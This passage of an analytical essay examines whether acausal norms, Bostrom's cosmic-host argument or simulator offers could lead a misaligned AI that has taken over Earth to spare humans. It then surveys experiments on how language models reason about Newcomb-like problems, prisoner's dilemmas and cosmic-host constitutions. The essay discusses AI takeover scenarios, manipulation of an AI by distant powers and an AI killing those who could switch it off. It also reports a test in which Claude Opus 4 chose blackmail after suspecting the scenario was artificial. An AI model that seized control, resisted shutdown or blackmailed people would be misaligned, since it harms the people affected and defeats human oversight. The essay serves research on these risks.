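Critch doesn't offer these norms as a way to make AI safe. He strongly suspects they are not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically.

### Would the norms protect the weak?

Humans facing an AI that has taken over have almost nothing to give in return for mercy. Oesterheld argues that cooperation can still protect those who can't repay it. In his "donation ladder", each person in a long line of similar people chooses between keeping $2 and giving $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person before them, and nobody knows their own place in the line. Your choice is evidence of what the person before you chose, so you can expect about $5 if you give and $2 if you don't.

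He applies this to a civilization that meets a much weaker one and could destroy it for its resources. Every civilization was weak once, and the stronger one here may still meet one stronger than itself. If it spares the weak, that is evidence that stronger civilizations with similar reasoning will spare it. Suppose destroying the weaker civilization is worth 1, being spared by a stronger one is worth 100, and sparing the weak raises the probability of being spared by ten percentage points. Sparing the weaker civilization is then better if the chance of meeting a stronger one is above 1 / (0.1 × 100), or 10%. An AI that had conquered the Earth might well put the chance that high, since it would know little about the rest of the galaxy.

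The argument can fail once everyone knows their rank. In a second version of the ladder, each person is told their position. The first has nobody above them, so they keep the $2. The second foresees this and does the same, and so on down the ladder. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might hide so that none can be sure it is the strongest. But an evidential AI that became certain no stronger power could reach it would lose this reason for mercy. Greenblatt's insurance pool has the same weakness.

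An updateless AI might keep to the policy that looked best before it knew its rank. It would also see the problem with making an exception for itself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that everyone should cooperate except people called Dennis. His reasoning is evidence only that other players will make exceptions for themselves. Similarly, an AI that doesn't apply a norm of mercy to its own victims should expect stronger powers not to apply it to theirs.

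In a "karma test", simulators would let an agent think it ruled its universe, then reward it according to how it treated weaker agents. Such tests would give even an AI that thought it was the strongest agent a reason to be merciful. Unlike Matolcsi's simulators, these simulators would care about mercy in general, not only mercy to humans. They would also avoid harsh punishments, since someone might be testing them too.

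Matolcsi suggested tampering with an AI's estimate of humanity's chances. In the boldest karma test, the simulators would also alter the agent's understanding of mathematics and logic, so that it couldn't trust even an apparent proof that alignment was impossible. This would answer Soares's worry that success might be extremely rare. But the simulators would need to keep the false mathematics consistent with everything the agent could check, and they would need a reason to run the tests. Simulators who were certain that nobody was above them would be in the same position as the first person on the ladder.

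Even if the norms existed, they might not cover humans. Oesterheld notes that cooperators lose nothing by excluding everyone who doesn't cooperate for these reasons, and most people have never heard of the reasons. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* supposed that the norms would cover anyone who honestly tried to discover and follow them, but a newborn baby can't do that. An AI's reason to spare humans would then come mainly from distant cooperators who care about humans. Treutlein notes that when two parties cooperate, a third can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

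### Distant powers that want something else

Distant minds can manipulate an AI that acts on what they want. Suppose a superintelligence far away simulates young AIs and promises each one a thousand times what it gives up, measured in whatever the AI values, if it turns its world over to the superintelligence's project. An AI that believed this would obey even if it saw only a 1% chance of being in such a simulation, and if it was in base reality, its makers would lose their world.

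A mature superintelligence could influence even a young AI that shared its makers' goals, by promising to create happy people elsewhere. The AI would be at a disadvantage, because the superintelligence might predict it in detail, while the AI could only guess what the superintelligence wanted and whether it would keep its promise. The AI might give the promise little weight for that reason, but it would be new to such arguments and could also make a serious mistake.

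Critch's norm of consent would forbid this kind of interference, but only among powers that follow it. One commenter compared humanity to explorers entering a jungle whose inhabitants may have norms among themselves that don't protect the explorers. Critch agreed that people were probably too unprepared to benefit much from existing norms.

People who fixate on one hostile bargaining partner can frighten themselves badly. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user with such fears about once a month. Critch recommends asking what a wide range of civilizations could agree to, rather than focusing on one, and taking time before accepting the answer. An AI that did this would be harder to manipulate, because a demand to hand over its world would benefit one distant power at the expense of many others.

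Developers could go further and train an AI never to act on guesses about distant minds. A superintelligence that foresaw this would gain nothing by simulating the AI. But the AI would then ignore Matolcsi's simulators as well. Developers can't give this training only to AIs that share their goals, because they can't tell which ones do. If they could, they would hardly need Matolcsi's offer.

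## Bostrom's argument for deferring to a cosmic host

In his 2024 draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom thinks we have reason to build AIs that care what distant powers want and let those preferences guide them. He calls these powers the cosmic host, meaning whatever being or beings have the preferences and agreements that dominate on the largest scale, which includes everything that exists, even any other universes. His recommendation is nearly the opposite of training an AI never to act on guesses about distant minds, which would make it hard for those minds to manipulate it.

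His argument has six steps:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may care about what happens in places it doesn't control.
3. It may influence those places anyway, because beings there anticipate how it will respond to them.
4. Its members may share norms.
5. If they do, we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
6. We therefore have reason to make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, which respects the norms as it grows more powerful.

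He is confident only of the first step. If it has a 90% chance of being true, and each of the next three has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance that a host with shared norms can influence places like ours is about 11%. That might still be enough to act on. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, an earlier draft about the nature of morality, Bostrom (2022) argued that even a small chance of cosmic cooperation working would justify some investment in it.

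### Who might be in the host

Bostrom thinks a cosmic host is likely because there are many ways for one to exist. If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it belongs to the host. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some theories in physics predict other universes, and many religions teach that there is a god. Humans may also one day build a superintelligence powerful enough to count as part of the host. Bostrom doesn't rely on aliens close enough for us to see, and says it is arguably unlikely that there are any.

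These possible hosts have little in common, and some of them don't support the later steps of the argument. A simulator could switch our world off, while a civilization in another universe could never affect it. If the only host is the superintelligence that humans are about to build, it has nobody else to defer to.

*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) gives the idea a religious reading in which the host functions as God. On this view, it is incoherent to trust that humans have a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. The inference is reasonable if civilizations like ours are common and often succeed. But a person could be hopeful about humanity and think we are among the first.

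### Influence at a distance

A host might care about people it can't reach because it wants them to do well. It might also have strategic reasons. For example, one member of the host could want humans to behave a certain way because a second member is predicting what humans do and will treat the first member accordingly.

Even a host with the power to intervene might choose not to. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it, but they refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy, though they still hope for that outcome. A simulator might hold back for the same reason, or because interfering would defeat the purpose of the simulation.

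The host can still affect things we care about in its own region, and make what it does there depend on what it predicts we will do here. Matolcsi's simulators would do this by giving planets to AIs that spared people. This method works only on someone who thinks about how the host will respond. Bostrom grants that humans hardly do, since we know little about cosmic norms and often don't want to follow them. A superintelligence might be better at working out the norms and more willing to follow them.

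The host might also gain influence later over a civilization that is out of its reach today, if that civilization meets more advanced aliens or its own superintelligence joins the host.

### How the host could come to share norms

In the 2022 draft, norms begin as patterns of praise and blame within a group, and powerful members have more influence over them. Bostrom takes a group's moral norms to be a slightly idealized version of the actual pattern. If your neighbours condemn you for a theft you didn't commit, you haven't broken a norm, because they would change their minds once they knew the facts. Groups are also nested, with a profession inside a country and a country inside humanity, and the host's norms would be at the top of this hierarchy.

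To explain why anyone at the bottom should care, Bostrom compares us to a worker in a company. Only the junior manager can reward or punish the worker, but the senior manager can reward or punish the junior manager. So the worker has a reason to know what the senior manager wants, even if they never meet.

The members of the host might come to agree because advanced societies develop in similar ways, perhaps with similar AI advisers. Bostrom suggests that nearly all alignment failures, in every civilization, might produce AIs with the same goals. Members with different goals might meet and negotiate, or predict one another's choices. He allows that the host might be badly divided, but even then its members could be like two countries at war that both want a strong arbitrator to stop the fighting.

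Whom the norms protected would depend on how they formed. Civilizations that meet can negotiate, but only those of similar strength will end up with anything like a norm. If one side can impose a rule while losing almost nothing, it is dominating the other. Messages between stars are also slow, and each side may be able to check only what happens at its borders. A norm that covered only borders would not protect people on a planet deep inside an AI's territory.

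Stronger civilizations might instead influence weaker ones without governing them, as empires on Earth have often done. They would have reason to if influence required fewer resources than conquest, but the stronger side would again largely set the terms. Norms could also arise without contact, through evidential cooperation, which requires the civilizations to reason alike.

### Hermits, sleepers and minds unlike ours

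Many advanced civilizations may have no interest in influencing anyone. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that civilizations tend to expand, because even if most of a society opposes expansion, a splinter group can launch its own probes once they take few enough resources. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum doubt that rapid growth can continue between the stars, where energy, materials and coordination would limit it. Others have suggested that old civilizations hide from dangerous neighbours, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient.

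If most advanced civilizations are hiding, asleep or indifferent, the cosmic host includes only a minority of them. This would weaken the case for treating its norms as the morality of the cosmos, but a powerful minority could still give an AI a prudential reason to obey.

The members must also think alike to some extent. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution doesn't tend towards humanlike intelligence. In his view, dolphins and octopuses never built radio telescopes because they didn't need them. This is a better reason to expect few members than to expect members that think differently from us, since a species that never develops technology won't join the host. But a species can be very good at technology and still have no concept of fairness.

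Advanced minds may not even converge on practical aims. Bostrom's earlier work suggested that agents with almost any goal would seek things like resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow modelled agents with randomly chosen desires and found much weaker tendencies, such as a preference for keeping later choices open. If he is right, an AI can't assume that distant powers want roughly what it would want in their place.

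### Four reasons to respect the norms

Bostrom gives one prudential reason to respect cosmic norms and three moral ones.

| Reason | Why we should respect the norms | Would it move an AI without moral motives? |
|---|---|---|
| Prudential | The host may treat us, or things we care about, according to how we behave | Yes, if it expects the response to affect its goals |
| Constitutive | Cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, are part of what morality is | No |
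| Derivative | Ordinary morality already tells us to cooperate, or to defer to others in some situations | No |
| Epistemic | The host probably knows more about morality than we do | No, though it might change the AI's beliefs about morality |

Bostrom illustrates derivative reasons with, for example, a shared sleeping compartment on a train. If all the other passengers want the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to keep it closed. Similarly, a guest follows the rules of the house, including odd ones.

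The epistemic reason assumes that moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone has agreed. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better at finding that truth than a typical member of the host, who knows more than we do about nearly everything else. An AI that wants only paperclips could accept this argument completely without changing what it does.

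Bostrom expects superintelligences to act on prudential reasons, but says that acting on moral ones may require a moral motive. If so, an AI whose makers failed to give it good values would have only prudential reasons to defer to a cosmic host. He also says that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty, so humanity might lose them as it learns more. An AI that took over could lose them too if it later became sure that no stronger power could reach it, unless it was updateless.

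The 2022 draft describes how people sometimes come to value for its own sake something that at first only helped them get a reward. Bostrom thinks moral motives may develop this way, and the process might make good behaviour last longer. For example, an AI that began by sparing people out of caution might come to care about them. But he adds that particular emotions and biases help this happen in humans and that psychopaths may lack them, and an AI may lack them too.

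### The good cosmic citizen

Parents usually have moral and selfish reasons to raise a child who respects the community's norms. Bostrom thinks we have similar reasons to make a superintelligence cooperative, modest and considerate of the host's interests. A good cosmic citizen might still use some of its resources for its own purposes. It might also have some influence over the norms, and could try to make peace if members of the host were fighting, though he warns that clumsy mediators can make things worse.

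The citizen doesn't decide how much say it has. Bostrom mentions several possible rules, including one vote per person, one per civilization, one per joule of energy, and rules that favour older or more powerful civilizations. Under one vote per joule, eight billion people on a single planet would have almost no influence. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever rule we find fairest.

He also suggests that the host might judge how a newcomer reached its decision. Approaching the host with a "hard maximizing mindset" could be wrong, and "game theory may be morally suspect". An AI without moral motives would respect the norms only because it had calculated that doing so was worthwhile, which may be the attitude the host dislikes.

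### What the host might want us to build

More controversially, Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence, which would give it far more influence over our region than it has through humans. This holds only if the host expects the region to be better with a superintelligence than without one. It would probably welcome a cooperative AI as a trading partner, but not a quarrelsome one. An AI that fully shares the host's values poses little risk to the host, because such an AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

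If the host wants superintelligence, it may dislike delays that make humanity less likely ever to build it. Bostrom calls this the main consideration about timing that seems important and at least moderately clear. He tentatively thinks the host hardly cares about the passage of time in itself. He considers it very unclear whether a later superintelligence would have a better or worse character.

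Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a company that is a year ahead of its rivals stops to check its safety measures. This pause limits itself because the rivals will catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to stop everyone from running advanced AI. This pause is more likely to become permanent, because opinions might harden and the agencies enforcing it might gain power while it lasts.

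A host that would object to humanity never building superintelligence might still accept some pauses. In the table, a good cosmic citizen is worth 1 to the host and no superintelligence is worth 0. The probabilities are invented and based on the assumption that a pause improves the AI's character, which Bostrom does not claim.

| Plan | Chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence | Chance that it is a good citizen if somebody does | Value if a bad one is worth 0 | Value if a bad one is worth −0.5 |
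|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Short pause | 10% | 70% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Pause that may become permanent | 20% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.44 |

With these numbers, the host prefers the short pause. If a bad superintelligence would do real harm, the host prefers even the riskier pause to no pause. Bostrom similarly allows that the host may want us to solve alignment first, as long as waiting doesn't make permanent failure much more likely and the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host.

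The host may also care more about how cooperative an AI is than about which goals it has. An AI's cooperativeness could depend on its decision theory and on whether its goals are resource-satiable. Bostrom thinks human values are fairly satiable, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. An AI that valued galaxies linearly would be indifferent between the two. If alignment failures tend to produce AIs with competing, resource-hungry goals, the host might therefore prefer that we succeed at alignment.

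The cosmic host might also prefer that we fail to align our AI. If failed alignment nearly always produces the same goal, and most of the host's members are themselves products of failed alignment, another such AI would probably share their goal. Whether that helps them depends on the kind of goal. An AI that wants high reward for itself doesn't help another AI that wants high reward for itself, even though the two goals sound identical.

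Bostrom adds that giving an AI highly satiable goals could be easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. But a satiable AI that wants only to keep its data centre running and logging high rewards might still kill everyone who could switch it off, even though it would leave nearly everything to the host.

### Can anyone know the norms?

An AI can't follow cosmic norms without some idea of what they require. Bostrom replies in the 2022 draft that we can make some guesses. He thinks we should avoid harming things on Earth that the host probably cares about, look for ways to cooperate that benefit everyone, and be humble and willing to learn. He also thinks we should secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms. He suspects that the norms might have a short version anyone could understand, such as "loving kindness".

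These guesses resemble advice people already give each other. That could mean that many kinds of mind arrive at the same advice, or that we are attributing our own ideals to the host. Bostrom admits that we may be able to learn the host's moral opinions only through our own moral thinking. He still thinks it is useful to ask how a dispute would look to an outsider, or what beings with a different evolutionary history might conclude.

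*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that we might learn about morality by observing what old civilizations don't do. They don't seem to use the energy of whole galaxies or settle every available planet, so we probably shouldn't either. The argument assumes that old civilizations are likely to exist and have made moral progress, but the sky would look just as empty if there were none.

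If such a norm existed, it would be good for humans, because an AI that didn't try to use every planet would have less reason to use ours. It is also in tension with the suggestion that we secure resources for the cosmos. Both are sensible guesses, but they would lead an AI to behave quite differently.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to do better than we can. It could certainly reason better, but reasoning alone may not show whether aliens exist or how they live. An AI that has just taken over one planet would have little more evidence about them than we do.

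### When the norms don't favour humans

Powerful beings may agree on norms that suit themselves. Bostrom asks whether his theory comes too close to saying that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". He answers that norms protecting the weak can still develop. An elite group might promise protection to ordinary people in return for support against another elite, or some of the powerful might be kind. Kind members of the host could also help the weak with their own resources, even if no norm required it.

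Bostrom also suggests that if we had grown up with the norm that might makes right, cruelty to the powerless might still have been wrong, because our word "wrong" refers to what our actual norms condemn, whatever people in that other world would say. But he wonders what depends on this. It matters very little for human survival, because an AI that followed a cruel norm would do the same things to people whether or not we called them wrong.

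A company that wanted to build superintelligence quickly, or to leave humans with no control over it, could also use the host as an excuse by claiming that it would approve, and nobody could check. Bostrom objects to caring *exclusively* about humans and other life on Earth, and to insisting that our own norms prevail at all costs, but he does not say that human interests count for nothing. In the 2022 draft he also says that we clearly can't ignore local norms, and may have to act like diplomats when they conflict with higher ones.

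Those replies limit how much we should defer, without specifying the limit. Bostrom's suggestion about keeping options open is more useful. We could save resources until we can hear from the host directly, or know about as much as it does. Killing everyone on Earth can't be undone, so an AI unsure what the host wanted would have a good reason to wait. However, he warns that cosmic norms may also require something of us now.

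### Would a good cosmic citizen spare its makers?

In the 2022 draft, Bostrom says we may want our AI "to cherish its parents and look after us in our old age", and that even a little of this might help us a lot. He presents this as something we could add to the AI's goals, not as a cosmic norm. People who had failed at alignment would probably have failed to add it. They would then be safe only if the host's norms protected them and the AI had a reason to obey those norms.

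The host's norms might well protect humans. Some members of the host may descend from evolved species that nearly lost control of their own AIs, and humans are an obvious example of something on Earth they would care about. Leaving us one planet would also take very few resources. Bostrom thinks a future with no concern for the weak would be much bleaker than one with some. He recommends rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed into your house as a way of cooperating with "the great unknown".

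A host made up mostly of misaligned AIs might instead treat a year's delay for the sake of humans as a serious offence, if its norms required newcomers to secure resources quickly. Its norms might also protect humans without leaving them free, for example by allowing the AI to keep a few of them in a reserve. Bostrom's guesses don't rule out either possibility.

Humans might have a stronger claim if they had deliberately built an AI that respected cosmic norms. The host would gain influence over our region through their work, and letting them live would be a very small reward for it. But they would have finished the work before the AI decided whether to reward them. An evidential AI would have a reason to do so if it cared about makers elsewhere and saw its own choice as evidence of how other AIs treat them. An AI that wants only paperclips wouldn't care about those makers, so it would need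 to expect something in return, such as distant powers making paperclips for AIs that had spared their makers.

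## What language models say when given these arguments

Researchers cannot ask a superintelligence what it would do for a distant civilization, but they can give today's language models the same kinds of problem. A model would respond to a simulation offer or an acausal trade as intended only if it reasoned well about being copied or predicted, and then acted on that reasoning.

### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

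In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do. Some are capability questions, which have correct answers, such as what evidential decision theory recommends in a given story. A model can answer these correctly without agreeing with the theory. Others are attitude questions, which ask what the model itself would do or recommend and have no agreed answer. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the 2024 paper found that models that did well on the capability questions or on general tests of ability were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

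The set has since grown into a benchmark called DTBench, which has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions by Epoch AI's count. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98%, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), so the best models understand these problems about as well as the benchmark can measure.

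More capable models still tend to favour evidential answers over causal ones. On the benchmark, the correlation between capability and favouring evidential answers was about 0.8 across all the models tested, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Nobody knows the cause. Anthropic's newer flagship models are also its more capable ones, so anything else that changed steadily between releases could produce the same pattern. Some people suspect that Anthropic trains its models on more text from LessWrong, where many writers favour one-boxing.

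The difference between evidential and updateless reasoning matters more for an AI that has taken over, because only an updateless AI might still spare people after learning that its world is real. DTBench seldom separates the two kinds of reasoning. Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, examined those on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory. Cooper found 13 where evidential, updateless and functional reasoning would all give the same answer, and only two where ordinary evidential reasoning differed from the others.

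Some attitude questions also measure more than a model's decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train another AI to reason causally, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as a causal answer, but a model could give it simply because the matter didn't seem worth a warning.

### How easily the answers change

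A model may not always follow the decision theory it says is correct. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, an August 2026 experiment, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which theory is correct. But in another researcher's informal test, Fable took both boxes when asked in the usual way, and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

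*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026. All seven took one box in the standard problem. The tester then reduced the amount in the large box from $1 million to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, on average, while taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010. Evidential and updateless reasoners should therefore take both boxes, as causal reasoners do.

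Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok made the same calculation as DeepSeek and still took one box. None of the three theories supports that choice with those numbers. The tester thought Grok might be acting on principle, but it may just have been repeating the usual answer to a well-known puzzle. Claude also kept to one box, reasoning that it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is right only if the predictor is almost never wrong.

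The tester also asked about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which an experimenter tosses a fair coin, wakes a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erases her memory of each waking. All seven models said that on waking she should put the chance of heads at one-third, though the tester could sometimes talk Claude into answering one-half. People who answer one-third usually count each possible waking equally. An AI that did the same would give more weight to histories with many simulated copies of itself, which would make the simulation offer more persuasive.

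### Games against similar players

Playing a game is closer to acting than answering a question about decision theory is. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In some tests, they told the model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. They ran each test ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

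Six of the nine models cooperated more as the similarity rose, and cooperated every time once it reached 80%. Their written reasoning suggested that they cooperated mostly to gain points for themselves, expecting a similar player to choose as they did, which is the logic of evidential cooperation. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that.

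The models were much worse at judging whether the similarity meant anything. Gemini and Claude still responded to a score that supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized such a score as noise, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A distant power, or a person, could easily exploit an AI that responded to any claim of similarity.

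Training can also change how a model plays. The Kimi experiment used a prisoner's dilemma between copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing, while a defector who met a cooperator got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers scored each answer against other answers that the model had given to the same prompt. If a fraction c of those cooperated, the scores were

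Cooperate: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

Defect: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

Defecting always scored one point more, so training reinforced it, even though the copies would have done better if they had all cooperated. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way.

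The new attitude appeared only in some contexts. Kimi never called it irrational to cooperate with a copy of itself before training, but did so 18 times out of 20 afterwards. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi answered no every time and defended cooperation in its reasoning.

The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train released models in quite this way. Still, the result shows that a developer could change an AI's decision theory without meaning to. An AI that follows causal decision theory could still accept a simulation offer while it was unsure whether it was in a simulation, but it would have no reason to make an acausal trade.

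### Constitutions for a cosmic host

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a March 2026 project by an independent researcher, tested whether constitutions, documents describing the values a model should follow, could make models defer to Bostrom's cosmic host. The project began with 37 clauses based on an early constitution for Claude. Six imaginary delegates then proposed amendments: a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School, and one who spoke for the cosmic host. The host delegate's share of the vote varied from 0% to 90%. Claude models did most of the drafting.

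The researcher put the finished constitutions into the prompts of several Claude, Gemini and GPT models, and of the open models Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3.1. Each model faced 30 moral dilemmas, which language models had written using themes from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. It had to choose among promoting human welfare, reducing suffering and doing what the cosmic host would prefer. Most models answered the dilemmas three times under each condition.

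Among the leading commercial models, Google's Gemini models moved furthest towards the host's preference, and Gemini 3 Flash moved further than Gemini 3 Pro. Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preference 18% of the time. The 90% constitution raised this to 35%, and the 10% version lowered it to about 3%. Even with the 90% constitution, the model ranked the host's preference last in 53% of its answers.

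Among OpenAI's models, which mostly chose to reduce suffering, GPT-5.4's choices hardly changed, and GPT-5.1 chose the host less often than before. The three Claude models responded to the 90% constitution in different ways, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
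| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Gemini might have been reacting to talk of aliens and simulations instead of following the argument. To check, the researcher wrote another constitution with no cosmic content and an instruction to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 25 points more often with this constitution than with none, and 17 points more often with the 90% version. For its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the increases were 26 and 12 points.

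This suggests that the decision theory influenced Gemini more than the cosmic language did. But the 90% constitution also gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and the new document did not. In one dilemma, the host's preferred option would have made trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models that had chosen it without a constitution rejected it under the 90% version, citing the rule about suffering. Removing that rule may explain part of Gemini's larger shift. The researcher also suggests testing a document of similar length and structure whose argument makes no sense.

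The researcher also gave the models the 81 attitude questions from the 2024 set. The 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards evidential decision theory, Claude Opus 4.5's 12 points and GPT-5.1's 6 points. So Opus 4.5 could agree more with evidential decision theory without caring much more about the host. One version of OLMo chose the host more often but moved towards *causal* decision theory on these questions, so understanding the argument probably wasn't why it chose the host.

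The samples are small. Three runs of 30 dilemmas give 90 answers, so Gemini 3 Pro's 17-point shift is about 15 answers and Opus 4.6's 3-point shift is about three. Repeated answers to the same dilemma are also weaker evidence than answers to new ones. Gemini's shift is large enough to take seriously, but small differences between the Claude models could easily be due to chance.

Gemini also sometimes misread its instructions. In two group discussions with Claude and GPT, it insisted that the 10% constitution expressed 90% confidence in the host, and in one it accused the others of hallucinating when they quoted the text. The researcher later couldn't reproduce the mistake.

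These tests measure how far models follow a document that someone gives them. An AI that had taken over would have no such document unless it chose to write one. The resistance of the Claude and GPT models is only weak evidence that an AI would reject cosmic arguments, because those models mostly preferred to help people or reduce suffering. An AI with those preferences might spare humanity without any offer, whereas Matolcsi's offer is meant for an AI that lacks them.

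### Models that suspect a test

Little published research seems to examine how models behave when told that later simulators may judge and reward them. The closest evidence comes from safety tests, where models often suspect that their surroundings are artificial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and doesn't always mention it. Today's models can therefore doubt that a situation is real without being given an argument about simulations.

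That doubt does not always make them behave better. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could achieve its goals only by blackmailing a user. The model noticed that the situation looked artificial and chose blackmail anyway. It may have thought that no real person would be hurt, and if so, its suspicion made it less careful. But nobody had promised it anything for restraint, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to an offer like Matolcsi's.

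A model that behaves well because it suspects a test isn't good evidence that the offer would work either. The model may expect its developer to retrain it if it misbehaves, but an AI that had taken over would have no developer to fear. That AI would need some reason to think that much more distant simulators cared about its conduct. *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a superintelligence would have no particular reason to think simulators cared what it did to humans. Matolcsi published his promise partly to provide such a reason.

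A more direct experiment would train a model to want something like paperclips, let it seize power in a simulated world, and see whether a promise of ten planets changed what it did next. The experiment would still work if the model suspected it was in a test, since the offer depends on that suspicion. But today's models usually reason for a few minutes at most before answering, while an AI that controlled the world could take far longer and could change its own decision theory before it chose.
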